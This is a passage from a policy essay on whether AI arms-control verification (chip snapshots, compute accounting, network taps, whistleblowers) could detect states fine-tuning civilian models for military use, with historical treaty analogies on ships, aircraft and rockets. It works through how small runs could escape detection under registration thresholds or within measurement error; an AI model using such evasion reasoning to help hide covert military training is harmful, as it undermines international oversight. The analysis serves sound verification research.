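The US campaign against Iran gives mixed support to their table. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is extensive automation of a task the theory treats as risky. The figure does not measure accuracy, and the strike on the Minab school, which resulted from an outdated record, is the kind of error the theory predicts. Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply data back through procurement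 to its suppliers. Goldfarb and Lindsay had expected logistics to be among the easiest tasks because peacetime bureaucracies keep orderly records. They were right that data would be the scarce input but too optimistic about the supply records.

Their argument also implies that some of the cost recurs. If AI becomes good at solving a problem, an intelligent enemy will change the problem, as Russian crews did when they repainted their bombers. A military model can therefore lose value faster than an AI office assistant.

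### Gilli and Gilli on know-how

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, reject the common view that a rising power can cheaply copy its rivals' arms. They compare Imperial Germany, which built battleships to match Britain's before the First World War, with China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite cyber-espionage and far better access to foreign technology.

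They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and much of the knowledge needed to make it is tacit, meaning that skilled people have learned it through practice and never fully written it down. Stealing the blueprints therefore does not provide that knowledge. In an interview with The Diplomat, the brothers said that tiny mistakes can destroy a system (Gady, 2019). Their examples include impurities in turbine blades, coding errors in flight-control software and an otherwise perfect part that corrodes because of the metal next to it. They said that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

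A file of weights is a working AI model, whereas a jet engine's blueprint only describes the engine, so a copy of the weights carries the results of the developers' experience. Tacit knowledge still matters for training a new frontier model and, to a lesser degree, for choosing good fine-tuning settings. A military team that downloads Qwen doesn't need to train a frontier model and can find good fine-tuning settings with a few dozen experiments.

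The argument is strong again when the team puts the model into a weapon. Claude could write flight software for the missile cell in Yemen, but the cell's rocket test apparently still failed. A coding agent can find errors in code, but it cannot detect an impurity in a metal part unless somebody measures the part and gives it the data.

Cheap drones are the hardest case for Gilli and Gilli's argument. In 2019 Mauro Gilli dismissed earlier excitement about them, arguing that basic countermeasures could defeat them, that reliable drones were hard to develop, and that most countries lacked the communications to operate them. Jamming in Ukraine has proved him right about countermeasures, but both armies responded by buying so many drones that they could afford to lose most of them, and later by adding terminal guidance. The brothers wrote in War on the Rocks that engineers refine a modern weapon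 until it reaches "Swiss-watch level of perfection". A $500 drone does not need that refinement, so their argument holds best for weapons that are too expensive to treat as expendable.

### What a state at war can do without

Much of this money goes toward making systems reliable, lawful and safe. An army that will accept more failures or more civilian deaths can spend less, and there have been several examples of this since 2022.

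Ukraine's government declined to regulate military AI and had no plans to start, according to Bondar (2024), in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*. Company engineers worked in workshops and repair vans near the front, watched their systems in combat and corrected them quickly. Combat took the place of testing on a range, and soldiers bore the risk.

Volunteers also did much of the system integration. Between 2014 and 2022 they gave the Ukrainian armed forces 11 systems for tracking the battlefield. The best known is Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, scouts, informants and allies. Bondar notes that even the US military finds it challenging to combine such sources. Delta shows that a country can build something like Maven's map without a budget as large as America's. Ukraine's official project with similar aims, Dzvin, was held up by bureaucracy.

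However, Delta took years to develop and relied on outside help. Volunteers started it in 2016, and the defense ministry took it over in 2023. Ukraine had more than 307,000 software and IT workers and 243 companies focused on AI, and it received help from Palantir, Starlink and Microsoft. Even so, Bondar judged in November 2024 that most AI on the battlefield was still experimental. A small armed group has no such workforce and few sensors to connect. It can avoid the cost of system integration only by giving up the capability that a system like Delta provides.

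Rich states cut these costs too. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had sharply reduced its efforts to test major weapons and assess the danger to civilians. By contrast, according to IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*, China reportedly tried DeepSeek's models first in military hospitals and training programs, where a mistake would usually do less harm than in combat. An army decides how much testing to pay for, so treaty negotiators cannot count on testing to slow a determined government.

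An army that skips tests may field a poor model, waste drones and hit its own troops, and it may not find out why. That risk should deter a commander who needs the weapon to work every time, but it would hardly deter one who launches a hundred cheap drones and needs ten of them to arrive.

### What AI agents save

AI agents also reduce the cost of system integration, much of which consists of writing software to connect programs that use different formats. The Yemen cell used agents in place of programmers. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's orders into missions for a swarm of drones. One successful team, led by Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into machine-readable instructions, as Toh and Ayoub report. Using a general model that can already interpret ordinary speech could spare engineers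 from building their own language interface.

Even if AI agents did all the work in Palantir's share of the TITAN order for free, Anduril's share would still come to about $8 million per station. The actual saving would be less than Palantir's full share, because Palantir's partners may also supply equipment, and someone would have to check the agents' code before relying on it for targeting.

Restrictions on military networks further limit the saving from agents. A military that keeps its systems closed loses some of the benefits of agents, as the official who complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil found. A small group with no secrets to protect, or a state willing to take the risk, can use agents freely, so they may help less careful users most.

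### Which conversions stay expensive, and for whom

Almost any organization with a few engineers can build a doctrine assistant cheaply. Drone guidance costs more because it requires building and flying drones, but volunteers working in garages have done it, and the cost per drone falls once a design works. An armed group can afford simple versions of both.

A targeting system that covers a whole theater of war remains expensive for anyone who does not already have one. It requires satellites or other sensors, secure networks, current data and thousands of trained users. A country at war can build a cruder version for less money if it has a large software industry and foreign help. Long-range missiles and stealth aircraft remain expensive even for governments that ignore safety and law, because a missile must still hold together in flight to be of any use.

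Conversion costs much less for a state that already owns such a platform. Most of the money in the table buys things that outlast any particular model, such as data connections, vehicles and trained staff, so a state that already has them pays only to fit in the next civilian model. After the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department's first priority was to have several. If engineers design a platform to accept several models, each new one should be easier to add. Hickey's convertibility cost can therefore be high for a newcomer and low for the United States, even when both start from the same model.

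### Expensive steps as targets for inspection

The costly steps also tend to leave more evidence than a training run does. Large systems need budgets and contractors. In March 2026, for example, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a long-term program with its own funding in the defense budget. TITAN stations travel on military vehicles, and satellites can observe exercises in the desert. New secure data centers need buildings and electricity. An inspector who cannot detect a two-chip fine-tuning run could look for these signs instead.

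Labeling is harder to observe. It may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is done by people at computers, in offices that look like any others from the outside. The main evidence is contracts, and how much outsiders can see of them depends on the government. NGA announced Sequoia's ceiling but posted the full request on a classified website. The Intercept had to sue for the AI companies' contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. A more secretive state might publish nothing, so an agreement would have to require declarations or rely on what inspectors can physically observe.

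Maven began in 2017 and took years to build, but its number of users doubled in less than nine months once the war with Iran began. Inspectors would have had plenty of warning while the Pentagon was building the platform, but very little as its use spread. An agreement that relies on these expensive steps for warning would work best against states that have not yet taken them.

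## Whether monitoring computing power can reveal a conversion

Budgets, field exercises and new secure data centers can show inspectors that a state is building a military AI system, but not which model it uses or how engineers changed that model. The most detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements rely instead on monitoring the chips used to train models. Few companies can make these chips, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them for months. But the SALUTE team fine-tuned its doctrine assistant on two or three chips in about three days.

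### How inspectors would check chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents an early and influential version of the idea, modelled on nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check which kind a state is producing. AI poses a similar problem because harmless and harmful models need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

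Under Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally copy the model weights in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy. The owner would keep a full record of each large training run, including its data and settings, and would have to show inspectors which run produced each hash. Inspectors could test the record by repeating parts of the run. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

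*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a much fuller plan. Each state would declare its large groups of chips and what it had run on them. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the state had no hidden chips. The plan offers six ways of doing this, called layers. Each layer should eventually be able to do all of this alone, with the others as backups.

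| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | A skilled owner may be able to break the security |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
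| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soon, but the technical methods need years of work. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion about most of the methods they reviewed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), although they think inspectors with physical access to data centers could often manage without the undeveloped technology.

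Baker and colleagues limit their plan to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They suggest that states might want to verify an agreement restricting frontier models specialized for military purposes, which could, for example, limit the weapons data in their training. They concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. They also point out that inspectors might be able to verify a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data but not one covering all of it, because a violation in the last few percent could take very little computation, as SALUTE's training did.

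### Why sampling works for very large runs

Inspectors do not need to open every chip to catch a large run. If a fraction *q* of an owner's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run and inspectors examine *s* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one piece of evidence is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

For a 90 percent chance, *s* must be about 2.3/*q*. Shavit calculates this for an owner with 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-center chip that most of these proposals use as their unit. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, spread over a year, would occupy 314 of them. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those 314 will have saved at least one in any given month. That makes *q* about 0.3 percent, so inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year.

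| Size of run | H100s occupied for a year | Chips to inspect each year, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (PaLM, 2022) | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 |

*Figures from Shavit, who assumes that the chips run at their full theoretical speed.*

The largest training runs are the easiest to detect. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA employed in 2021.

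The same method would not reliably detect SALUTE, which used 166 GPU-hours, or about seven chip-days. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the chips would have saved 0.7 snapshots on average, with about a 50 percent chance of saving none. Inspectors would therefore miss about half of such runs even if they examined every chip in the country. Chips could save snapshots more often, but each snapshot briefly stops the chip, and in a large training run thousands of other chips may have to wait for it.

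Shavit acknowledges that the system does not cover small-scale training. Shavit's examples of the harm it would miss include a vision model for terrorist drones and the fine-tuning of an existing large model. Extending the system to such cases would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

### A day on sixteen chips

The strictest well-developed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further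 training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval or monitoring.

These limits are not meant to stop military models, but they show how far down a serious proposal is willing to go. SALUTE is still below all of them. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100 in the number format that training commonly uses, so 166 B200-hours equal roughly 380 H100-hours. On 16 H100s, the largest group that an owner could leave unregistered, the run would take:

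380 ÷ 16 ≈ 24 hours

This assumes that the work divides evenly among the chips and that the H100s use their capacity as efficiently as the B200s did. Neither would be exactly true, but even if the run took two or three days, it would be just as hard to notice. The team's own three B200s equal only about seven H100s, so it would not have needed to register them either. The run used an estimated 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one forty-third of the threshold for monitoring. Even if the chips had worked at full theoretical speed throughout, the run would have used only about a seventh of the threshold.

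MIRI has since broadened its definition of a registered group of chips. Under the old definition, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a cheater could have trained a large model across many small groups, each just under the limit, linked over the internet. The new definition also covers any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, which nearly doubles the cost of cheating and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. The cheater would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians visiting each one could report it. A fine-tuning team needs one site and perhaps one technician, so none of this makes such a team easier to find.

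*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that chips become harder to detect from outside as a facility shrinks. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. With 1,000, it can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket. With 100, it fits in a 12-metre container and draws about as much power as an ordinary commercial customer, of which there are millions. In one test, a program for spotting data centers in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Three B200s would draw about 7 kilowatts at the same rate, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

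The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal a site with 10,000 H100s or more, and that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may have no traceable owner. Even if an inspector accounted for 95 percent of all chips, the rest would be enough to run hundreds of thousands of doctrine assistants.

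Records of who has the chips might be more useful. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments could introduce in about a year. These would cover where exported chips are, whether buyers and cloud customers are legitimate, and whether anyone uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. Checks on customers could expose a military institute that buys or rents chips under its own name, but a contractor that rents three chips for three days would look like thousands of other customers.

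### Hiding a run in a declared data center

A state could run the conversion at a declared site instead of a hidden one. Inspectors would then rely on what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They would estimate how much work the chips did, from power meters or hours of use, and subtract the work that the owner has declared and proved. Any remainder larger than the error in the estimate is suspicious.

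Suppose that a site has 10,000 H100s running around the clock for 30 days, and that inspectors can measure their work to within 1 percent:

10,000 × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

1% of 7.2 million = 72,000 chip-hours

72,000 ÷ 380 ≈ 190 runs the size of SALUTE's

The example assumes that inspectors have no other evidence and that the owner can use the whole margin. An actual owner would not know exactly how large the error was and might leave some of the margin unused. But the owner needs only one run, which would take 0.005 percent of the site's monthly work. Inspectors would have to be about 200 times as accurate to notice it.

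An error rate of 1 percent is optimistic. Baker and colleagues mention that when Meta trained its Llama 3 models, the speed of its chips varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, though they do not predict an error rate. The efficiency of an honest owner's software varies too, and inspectors who set the expected efficiency too high would accuse honest owners of cheating.

Sensors can also record how power use rises and falls during a job, which differs by type of job. This might reveal that a chip was training a model when its owner had declared that it was answering customers' questions, but not whether the training data was military or civilian. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use could reliably distinguish even broad types of work if a well-equipped state tried to disguise them.

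They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might, for example, divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The data center could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to carry out a very large training run efficiently. One of those groups could fit about 40 runs the size of SALUTE's.

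### Which layers could still reach small runs

Baker and colleagues suggest that two of their layers, security features in chips and network taps, might also work for small deployments of frontier models. They do not expect sensors to work, because a small deployment could fall within the margin of error, or staff reports and interviews to work, because few people would be involved. The same reasons apply to small training runs, which they do not discuss in that passage. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. SALUTE had only eight authors, and a government could easily choose eight people it trusts.

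A chip could record a three-day job as reliably as a three-month one if it logged all its work, rather than the occasional snapshots Shavit proposes, and if its owner could not switch the logging off. Existing chips cannot guarantee the second condition. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student with a laptop, broke an Intel security component that had been certified as highly secure. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

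Network taps avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors and owners could both examine the devices before installation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture the traffic in and out of a group of chips for later checking. The gateway is only a schematic design so far, but if it worked, it could record the training data going in and the finished model coming out. A model with 8 billion weights usually takes up about 16 gigabytes, too much to pass through such a gateway unnoticed. A tap that recorded only a sample of the traffic between servers would probably miss a job that ran inside a single server.

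Even a complete record would not show inspectors which fine-tuning runs were military, because fine-tuning is legal and common, and a large data center may do it every day. To find the military runs, someone has to examine the data, and states would worry that this could expose their secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The program might search a company's training data for weapons material and report to inspectors only whether it found any. The British government's AI Security Institute has already tried a version of this for safety tests with Anthropic.

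This is a promising answer to Vaynman and Volpe's objection that inspections reveal too much, but it needs a definition of military data that a program can apply. In the largest stage of SALUTE's fine-tuning, about a fifth of the examples were military, and a search would have found them easily. But they came from public documents that a civilian company might also use to train a general model. A program that flagged every such document would produce many false alarms, and one that searched only for secret documents would have missed SALUTE.

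### Reinforcement learning could make some conversions visible

Converting a civilian model into a doctrine assistant is relatively easy to hide. Training a model to plan an operation or break into an enemy's network may take more than examples of good answers. Developers now teach such skills mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A military could use a war game or a simulated network to score the attempts.

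This kind of training uses far more computation than SALUTE's, and the amount has grown quickly. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75 percent of its pre-training computation. OpenAI increased its use more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two successive reasoning models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of total computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent to about 28 percent as models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights. Those models are tiny, so the figures are weak evidence of the right share for a frontier model, but they also suggest a trend toward more reinforcement learning.

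The developers of MiMo-V2.6, a Chinese model family, used thousands of GPUs in a single reinforcement-learning run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost at $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and was still rising as spending increased. Its run cost about 1,600 times as much as SALUTE's final run, and thousands of GPUs in one place are much easier to find than the three used for SALUTE.

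No military has published the cost of a comparable run. The nearest civilian example is a specialist model for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The team never had more than 368 B200 chips, equivalent to about 840 H100s. The model's score on a test of long legal tasks rose from 70.6 to 85.7, close to the 86.9 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but its coding score fell by four points.

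The table compares the three runs with the two detection limits. It treats DeepSeek's H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, as ordinary H100s, and assumes that Thomson Reuters used all 368 chips for the full three weeks.

| Run | H100-hours | Time on 16 H100s | Share of a month's work at a 10,000-H100 site |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALUTE | 380 | 1 day | 0.005% |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 100,000 | 9 months | 1.4% |
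| Thomson, final run | Up to 420,000 | Up to 3 years | Up to 6% |

A military version of Thomson would be a reasonable target for inspectors. Satellites would probably miss 368 chips, but the owner would have to register them under MIRI's agreement, and Thomson's training run used about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, over four times the agreement's limit for further training of an existing model. Training all the weights of a model also usually takes about 16 bytes of chip memory per weight, or some 6,400 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-397B, which is five times what the agreement allows an unregistered group to have. But an 8-billion-weight model needs only about 130 gigabytes, which fits on one B200.

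A patient owner could still get around some of this. If Thomson's run were spread over six months in a declared data center, it would take about 1 percent of the site's computing work, the same as the assumed error. Engineers can also train a small set of added weights and leave the rest unchanged, which needs much less memory. Reinforcement learning may be harder to distinguish from ordinary use than older kinds of training, because most of the work is running the model to produce attempts.

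A military may also need to do little training of its own, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the benefit of its developer's reinforcement learning. A state that wants a general planner may find that the civilian version already plans well enough, and spend its effort on tools and data. Chen and colleagues also made a version of the large Qwen model with mainly its values changed, such as its political neutrality. That took about 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only twice as much as SALUTE. A military that wanted to change how a frontier model responds to certain subjects might need a run of that size, which inspectors would almost certainly miss.

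### Running a model for a whole army

Both training and mass deployment need chips, and Baker and colleagues cover both. A model that serves an army has to answer a great many questions, and the number of chips this takes depends mostly on the model.

Suppose that 100,000 people, about as many as now use Maven, each make 25 requests a day. Park and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds per answer for their finished model. If each answer occupied one chip for that long, the whole force would need:

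100,000 × 25 × 0.4 seconds = 1 million chip-seconds a day

That is about 12 chips running continuously, or a few dozen to handle busy hours. Sharing a chip among several users would reduce the number further. An army could also run a model like EdgeRunner's on its soldiers' laptops, without a data center.

A frontier model that works through a plan in many steps needs much more computation. If each request took a thousand times as much, the same army would need about 12,000 chips, and satellites can usually find a site that large. Large-scale use of the best models should therefore be visible. But finding the site would not show that anyone had modified the model, since an army can run an unaltered civilian model on the same chips.

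### Evidence from data, people and tests

Data purchases can show what someone intends to build. A contract to label thousands of radar images of missile launchers is strong evidence that the buyer wants a model to recognize them, but it does not identify the base model or prove that training took place. The absence of a contract proves even less, since the SALUTE team did not need one. Baker and colleagues list financial audits as a supplementary check, but a $1,580 training run would not stand out in any defense company's accounts.

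Staff records can show that an organization has the skills to convert a civilian model. If engineers who fine-tune language models move to an institute that designs missiles, inspectors have a reason to ask what they do there. But the engineers may be working on office software, and the same few people could do both that and a military conversion.

Flight tests prove that a weapon works, which matters more to an enemy than how the software was made. They do not show whether the developers retrained a public model, trained a new one or wrote a simple tracking program. If inspectors recover a drone with unencrypted software, they may be able to trace the model's origin by comparing its weights with those of public models.

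A whistleblower can provide the most direct evidence of modification. Someone on the team that did the work could name the base model, describe the data and identify the machine used for training. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspecting side, since a government might be watching their phones and computers. There they could say whether their employer's declarations matched what they knew. If everyone had to go, a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Financial rewards and asylum might persuade more people to speak.

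A small, loyal team might produce no whistleblower, and there will be fewer human witnesses as AI agents do more of the work. A single report could also be mistaken, or a lie by a rival's intelligence service.

Inspectors would need to confirm a tip, but a good one makes that much easier. They would know which machine to examine and when it was used, so they wouldn't have to search millions of chip-hours for one short run. Under MIRI's agreement, they could demand an inspection of the site. If the owner had kept the kind of record that Shavit proposes, inspectors could repeat part of the training with the declared data and check whether it produced the same weights. An owner who had used other data would have to forge a record that passed this test or refuse to hand one over. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. That is reasonable if the rules required the owner to record the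 run, but no threshold proposed so far would require a record of a run as small as SALUTE's.

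## Earlier agreements on ships, aircraft and rockets that could be converted

Even before AI, civilian technology could be converted to military use without inspectors seeing it. A century ago, a navy could put guns on an ocean liner, and governments feared that an air force could fill airliners with bombs. Later, the same rocket could carry a satellite or a nuclear warhead. Diplomats tried to write rules for all three, and most of the rules that worked relied on physical facts, such as the size of a ship, that have no obvious counterpart in a model file.

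### Guns on merchant ships

The oldest of these rules allowed conversion and tried to make it public. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907* (1907), the King of Prussia invited shipowners in 1870 to place their vessels in the German navy. Critics asked whether this broke an earlier promise not to use privateers, private ships licensed to attack an enemy. Over the following decades, governments accepted that a navy could take in merchant ships, and in 1907 they agreed on conditions for doing so.

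*Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships* (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) required a converted ship to be under the direct control of its state and bear the external marks of a warship. The ship needed a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline, and the state had to announce the conversion in its list of warships as soon as possible. The convention provided for no inspectors. A ship that did not meet the conditions lost the legal rights of a warship, so enforcement was left to the enemies it met at sea.

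The negotiators could not agree whether a state might convert a merchant ship into a warship on the high seas, or convert it back before the war ended. Leaving either question open would be a serious gap in a rule about AI, because a scaffold can switch from civilian to military work and back in minutes.

External marks were also easy to leave off. In the First World War, Britain used Q-ships, warships disguised as merchant vessels, to lure submarines to the surface. According to Vaynman and Volpe, these ships contributed to the start of unrestricted submarine warfare. In the Second World War, modified tankers and grain ships flew civilian flags while operating aircraft against submarines.

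A companion agreement, the *International Convention Relative to the Status of Enemy Merchant-Ships* (UK Treaty Series, 1910), protected merchant ships that were in enemy ports when war broke out. Article 5 excluded ships whose build showed that they were meant for conversion into warships, so a ship's design could count as evidence of intent.

In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan went further and restricted the preparation of merchant ships in peacetime. Article XIV of the Washington Naval Treaty (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) prohibited them from preparing these ships for weapons, "other than the necessary stiffening of decks" for guns of up to 6 inches. An ordinary deck may not withstand the recoil of a naval gun, so stiffening it in advance saves time if war comes. The exception was tolerable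 because the treaty let battleships carry 16-inch guns, so a liner with 6-inch guns could hunt cargo ships but not threaten a battle fleet.

The treaty also defined when an old warship no longer counted as a warship. Within six months, its owner had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, torpedoes, radio, aiming instruments and aircraft platforms, along with either the armor or the engines. The owner could not turn the ship back into a warship, with a narrow exception for aircraft carriers.

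No foreign inspectors checked compliance. Vaynman and Volpe explain that intelligence services could do so because warships had heavy guns and armor that merchant ships lacked, and because shipyards built warships in plain sight over long periods. The successor treaty of 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the deck rule and added a requirement that states give at least four months' notice before altering a completed ship in a way that moved it into a limited category.

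Japan got around the limits by designing naval support ships that it could rebuild as aircraft carriers. One of them, the submarine tender *Takasaki*, became the carrier *Zuihō* in 1940 after about a year of work. Japan had left the treaty system at the end of 1936, but Article XIV would not have prevented the conversion even if Japan had stayed, because it covered only merchant ships.

### Airliners and the fear of bombers

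The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force and stopped it from making or importing any aircraft for six months. The Allies extended the production ban and in 1922 replaced it with limits on performance. A German aircraft counted as military if, among other things, it could fly faster than about 170 km/h, climb above 4,000 metres or carry more than 600 kilograms.

Allied inspectors had wide access to German industry, but they often could not distinguish general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, as they had been ordered to do. Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, report that many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. One company made artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors had to keep returning, sometimes without warning, and Germany tolerated this only because it had lost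 the war.

The performance limits lasted four years. Junkers and Dornier moved some of their production abroad, airliners in other countries kept improving, and the Allies dropped most of the limits in 1926. A decade later the Junkers Ju 52, a successful airliner, served as a bomber in the Spanish Civil War.

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, had to consider airliners as well as bombers. If all states gave up their bombers, the one with the largest airline might become the strongest air power. France proposed putting civil aviation under international control and heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations. A British draft of March 1933 proposed abolishing military aircraft altogether if states could first agree on effective supervision of civil aircraft, but they never reached that agreement. Germany and the United States were among the opponents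 of international ownership. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference petered out in 1934.

### Tankers that looked like bombers

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited heavy bombers but not the tankers and patrol aircraft that shared their airframes. These aircraft were exempt only if they had "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed they could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to add such features to 31 tankers within six months of the treaty taking effect. The treaty also prohibited converting transports and other aircraft into heavy bombers or into carriers for long-range cruise missiles. At the time, American planners were studying the Boeing 747 as a missile carrier.

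Each side relied on its own satellites to check compliance with the treaty. To help the Soviet Union count the B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, the US Air Force added a rounded fairing to them, visible from above, where the wing met the body. The treaty never entered into force because the US Senate did not ratify it. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway, but the United States exceeded one of them in November 1986.

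### Rockets for satellites and warheads

In the 1950s, space rockets were often converted missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 intercontinental missile, and the United States put its early Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, and its negotiators had to decide how to treat space rockets, which could be converted into missiles. Vaynman and Volpe describe the plan from archival documents. Each side could build unlimited space rockets but would have to declare the factories, announce every launch, let inspectors look at the rocket beforehand, and explain what each rocket was for. The requirement to explain each rocket's purpose was meant to prevent a state from stockpiling space rockets for conversion. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American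 officials privately had doubts about them too, because inspectors might learn about US warheads.

By the early 1970s the problem had largely disappeared, because missiles and space rockets had become different enough for American analysts to tell them apart in satellite photographs. Armed forces wanted missiles that could survive an attack and launch at short notice, so they put them in hardened silos or on trucks and came to prefer solid fuel. Space agencies kept using large liquid-fueled rockets to lift heavy loads, launching them from open pads after days of preparation. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union in SALT I and SALT II.

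The 1991 START arms reduction treaty dealt with the remaining overlap between missiles and space rockets by counting a long-range missile as a missile even if its owner used it to launch satellites. It also limited the number of missile launchers at space launch sites. Inspectors visited military bases but did not need access to civilian rocket factories or launches.

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, exporting governments agreed to refuse nearly all sales of complete rockets that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, including space rockets as well as missiles. The regime is informal, and nobody verifies compliance. It can slow a buyer down, but it has not stopped countries that can build rockets themselves. India and Israel used solid-fuel motors from their civilian space programs to advance their long-range missiles, and analysts worry that Iran may do the same.

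### What Vaynman and Volpe found in 29 episodes

These cases come from a larger set. Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every weapon and weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution, which gave them 24 technologies. They split five of these into two periods each because the technology had changed so much, making 29 episodes.

To rate distinguishability, they asked whether the civilian and military versions looked different, developed along different paths, appeared in different places and took long to convert. To rate integration, they considered how many uses the technology had and how much each unit cost. They rated both properties as high or low, then used treaty texts and records of failed talks to see what had happened.

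| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, agreements in both (such as long-range rockets after 1970) | 16 episodes, agreements in all, three of them imposed on defeated states (such as warships, where states negotiated) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, agreements in three (such as nuclear technology) | 5 episodes, one agreement, with no means of verification (biological weapons) |

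The bottom-right corner, called the "dead zone", contains biotechnology after 1953, cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and space technology since 1970.

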